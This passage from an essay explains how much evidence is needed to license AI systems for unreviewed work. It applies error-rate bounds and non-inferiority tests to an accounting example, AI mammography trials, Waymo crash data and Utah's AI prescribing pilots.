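An AI that did all 220 of GDPval's published tasks without a severe error could still make one in up to 1.4% of tasks. That is seven times the rate of the expert in the earlier example, who made one in 0.2% of tasks. To show that its rate is below 0.2%, the AI would have to do about 1,500 tasks without a severe error. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes to assess each task. At that pace, assessing 1,500 tasks would take about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person, though tax letters would take less time.

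A good system can easily fail such a test. An AI with a true severe-error rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 1,500 letters without a severe error. The firm could allow one severe error if it checked about 2,400 letters, or two if it checked about 3,150. It has to choose the sample size beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding letters until the AI happened to pass.

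These figures also assume that the accountants notice every severe error. If they catch half, finding none in 1,500 letters shows only that the rate is below 0.4%.

Repeating tasks doesn't solve the problem, because running the 220 tasks seven times each would produce 1,540 pieces of work but still cover only 220 situations. The model that left the deadline out of Anna's condo letter in all five attempts would have left it out in a sixth, and repeating her question would not have revealed which other deadlines it omits.

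### When the test differs from the work

The rule of three applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose one client in 20 owns property abroad, the test includes no letters for these clients, and the AI makes a severe error in 10% of the letters for them. Its overall rate of severe errors is then at least 0.5%, but it could still pass the test with 1,500 clean letters.

If the firm instead draws 1,500 letters at random from its ordinary work, about 75 will concern property abroad, and a 10% error rate among those will almost certainly show up. If all 75 have no errors, the upper bound on that group's error rate is still 4%. The firm could reasonably keep reading the letters about foreign property and stop reading the rest.

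The cases can also change after the test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram because the scores had shifted.

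A model update raises the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the update helped most with cancers that radiologists were already finding. The newer version gave its highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers found only between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

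Strictly speaking, each new version of the model needs a new test. The accounting firm could avoid most of the work by running its 1,500 test letters through the new model and having accountants read only the letters in which the advice had changed. If they find no errors in those either, the old upper bound still holds for the new model.

### A margin set in advance

The rule of three gives an absolute limit on the error rate. To compare the AI with its own staff, the firm could use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the AI is worse than the staff by more than a margin that the testers chose before seeing the results. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a small enough test will rarely find one even if the AI is worse.

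Severe errors need a separate non-inferiority margin. System B won 80% of its comparisons, so it would pass any sensible non-inferiority test of average quality, even though it made severe errors ten times as often as the expert.

The Google study tested missed cancers and false alarms separately, each with a 5% margin. The AI identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the AI found about two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms, so the radiologist would have scored higher on a count of correct answers. The AI is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and most women would surely say it is.

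If the 5% margin means five percentage points, the AI could have increased false alarms from 48 to nearly 98 per 1,000 healthy women and still counted as non-inferior.

Showing non-inferiority on rare errors also takes a very large number of tasks. Suppose the AI and the staff both make severe errors in 0.2% of letters, and the firm wants to show that the AI's rate is at most 0.1 percentage point higher. For an 80% chance of success, it would need about 31,000 letters from each. A single firm can't do that, though a group of firms or a software vendor might be able to.

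### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish researchers did run a non-inferiority test on a rare and serious outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

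The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening did not find and that was discovered before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers set a 20% margin in advance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates in the first row.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
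| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was just inside the 20% margin, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was non-inferior on this outcome, but not that it was better. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, about 88 each, the range would have extended to about 34% more and AI-supported reading would have failed the test. So even in a trial of more than 100,000 women, the AI group needed fewer interval cancers than the other group to show non-inferiority.

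The interval cancers matter because finding more cancers at screening isn't always an improvement, as some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. An AI that found many of these while missing dangerous ones would have both a higher detection rate and more interval cancers. That doesn't seem to have happened in the trial, where the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimeters (38 compared with 48).

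This is strong evidence for a license to have one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, which cut the reading workload by 44%. It doesn't support removing the remaining radiologist, because a person read every mammogram in the trial. The version study also gives a reason for caution, since more than half of its interval cancers had scored below 10.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so their crash rates reflect driving that no one reviews as it happens. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The company puts the reduction in injury crashes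 at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

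The rarest outcomes are harder to compare. Over the study period, the federal data contained no fatal crash involving a driverless or supervised car of this kind. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. US drivers average roughly one per 100 million miles, so Waymo would have needed about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher.

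Serious injuries are common enough to be informative. EVwire reports Waymo's own figures for more than 220 million miles through March 2026, which show 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would be at least 80% if Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right.

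Part of the difference in injuries between driverless and human crashes comes from empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from several companies and includes only crashes above a minimum severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars had no passenger to injure. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries because a car is empty are still a real benefit, but they aren't evidence of better driving, and miles driven without a passenger provide no transport.

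Critics also object to the baseline. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, since drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This is a good argument for building more transit, but it doesn't help someone choose between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver. For that choice, a fairer comparison is with people driving new cars that have modern safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those drivers, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all drivers.

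The evidence supports a license for one company, Waymo, on certain roads. Its driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study. Their crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where they had driven too little for the figure to mean much. Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its charts because it has too few miles there. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

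### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah instead lets an AI start on a small scale under close review and loosens the review as results come in. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI examines photos of a patient's face and prescribes acne treatment.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

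The table combines the state's rules with the patient numbers in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The last column applies the rule of three, assuming the AI has made no severe error by the end of the stage.

| Patients | Review by physicians | Upper bound on the severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 3% |
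| About the next 500 | Physicians check prescriptions after the AI has issued them | 0.5% |
| Later patients | Physicians check at least 10% each month | – |

In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, Sunil (2026) writes that the second stage ends at the 500th prescription, which would make the bound 0.6%.

To leave the first stage, an AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and catch every hard stop, meaning a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires it to hand over the case. The hard-stop rule is a critical-error gate, and it is more useful than the agreement threshold because an agreement rate, such as Doctronic's 99.2% match with clinicians, doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

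But 100 patients are too few for the gate to test much. If ten of them have a condition that should stop the AI, and it catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. Under the state's general rules, the AI needs a clean record over "hundreds of cases," which would be stronger evidence. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases without an error would be excellent evidence if they resembled real patients, but the number of cases tested doesn't show how many errors the AI made.

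The drug list justifies the pilot more than the patient numbers do. By limiting the AI to mild treatments, the state limits how much harm an error can cause, and so lowers the expected harm even when the error rate is uncertain. The office says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

The monthly sample is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. If physicians check a random tenth of prescriptions, then on average nine bad ones go unchecked for every one they examine, whatever the error rate. Patients' complaints could reveal a problem sooner, and a severe adverse event puts the AI back under full review. But a patient whose poorly chosen cream doesn't help may stop using it without complaining.

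### The dispute over refills

The earlier Doctronic pilot shows how much the details of such a plan matter. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wanted to suspend the pilot, argued that each refill requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions and to confirm that the medicine still works. Without these checks, it said, a patient could stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The harm from skipping them develops slowly, so a short pilot could easily miss it.

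The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the program was already safe because a physician was still approving every refill. It added that the AI must ask about side effects and interactions, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. This defends the first stage well, but it isn't evidence that the later stages will be safe, which was the board's deeper worry.

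Utah has since tightened the plan. Doctronic's AI could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. The change is important because the drug lists in Utah's refill pilots include as many as 200 medicines, and 250 refills across a list that long average little more than one per drug. Even with this change, 250 refills without an error leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for each group.

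About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. These results are encouraging for an AI whose every decision a physician checks. They come mostly from the company, although the state says it verifies key figures.

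### What each test would have decided

We can use the three cases to compare possible tests for granting a license. In the table, we assume that a win rate counts ties and must exceed 50%, and that an acceptance rate must reach 95%.

| Test | Mammograms with AI | Acne prescriptions | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Permit | Probably permit | Permit |
| Acceptance rate | Permit | Permit if physicians agree 95% of the time | Permit |
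| Severe errors compared with experts | Permit one reader for most mammograms | Block for now | Permit in cities with enough miles |
| Calibrated abstention | Permit one reader, block none | Too few hard stops to tell | Unclear |
| Monitored outcomes | Permit after two years of follow-up | Permit a small start | Permit expansion |

The win rate permits everything because most cases are ties. Two ways of reading mammograms give the same answer for nearly every woman, and nearly every taxi ride ends without a crash whoever is driving. If ties didn't count toward the win rate, it would be close to zero and would block all three. Either way, the result doesn't depend on how dangerous the failures are.

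An acceptance rate is similarly weak when failure is rare. Screening or follow-up found cancer in only about eight in 1,000 women in the AI group. A program that called every mammogram normal would therefore be right more than 99% of the time, more often than either group in the trial, but would find no cancer. An acceptance rate is much more useful for tasks in which failure is common, such as the freelance projects that clients usually rejected.

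Comparing an AI's severe errors with those of experts is the only test that separates the cases. It would block the acne AI because 100 patients are too few and because nobody has published how often physicians miss the same hard stops. That is arguably too strict, since the drug list rules out most of the severe errors the test is meant to catch. The test would also block driverless taxis from companies that don't publish their mileage, which seems right.

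Calibrated abstention can support a partial license by identifying which cases need more people, but only if the AI can stop safely. A letter can wait on the partner's desk, but a car that stops because it is unsure may block an ambulance. Streetsblog lists blocked emergency vehicles among recent incidents that crash rates leave out.

Monitored outcomes are the most convincing evidence but the slowest to arrive. They also can't justify the first unreviewed case, because nobody has any outcomes yet. Waymo's injury record exists only because someone let its cars drive millions of miles. The accounting firm can avoid this problem by collecting evidence while the partner still reads every letter. At 500 letters a month, it would have its 1,500 letters in three months, and the partner's review would protect clients throughout.

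### The cost of waiting

Some object that demanding this much evidence harms people the AI could have helped. Fortune (2026) reported that Utah officials hope automatic refills will prevent lapses in medication and relieve rural clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce says shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. Fadul argues that an AI that handles acne frees dermatologists to treat melanoma. NOHARM's finding that doing nothing is often worse than AI advice also supports the objection.

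Driverless cars show the harm of delay most clearly. By Waymo's count, its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes over those 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. A regulator that insisted on 300 million miles without a death before allowing any driverless rides would have given up that benefit. It makes more sense to base the first decision on injuries, which are common enough to measure early, and to keep watching for deaths. That works for cars because the reduction is at least as large for serious injuries as for minor ones. The accounting firm can't assume the same of its letters, because the rate of small slips may be a poor guide to the rate of severe errors.

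Waiting would do the firm's clients little harm. Suppose the AI makes severe errors in 0.1% of letters and the staff in 0.2%. If the staff write 1,500 letters while the firm waits, clients suffer 1.5 more severe errors on average than if the AI had written them. But if the AI has system B's rate of 2%, sending 1,500 of its letters unread causes 27 more severe errors on average than the staff would have made. If the partner reviews the AI's drafts during the test, clients can receive AI-drafted letters before it ends.

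The objection is much stronger where no professional is available to do or review the work, since an AI could then deserve a license even if it makes more severe errors than an expert would. But the license should cover only people who have no better option, and someone has to show that the AI reaches them. Three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages. If most of Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a doctor, a shortage of doctors doesn't justify holding its AI to a lower standard.
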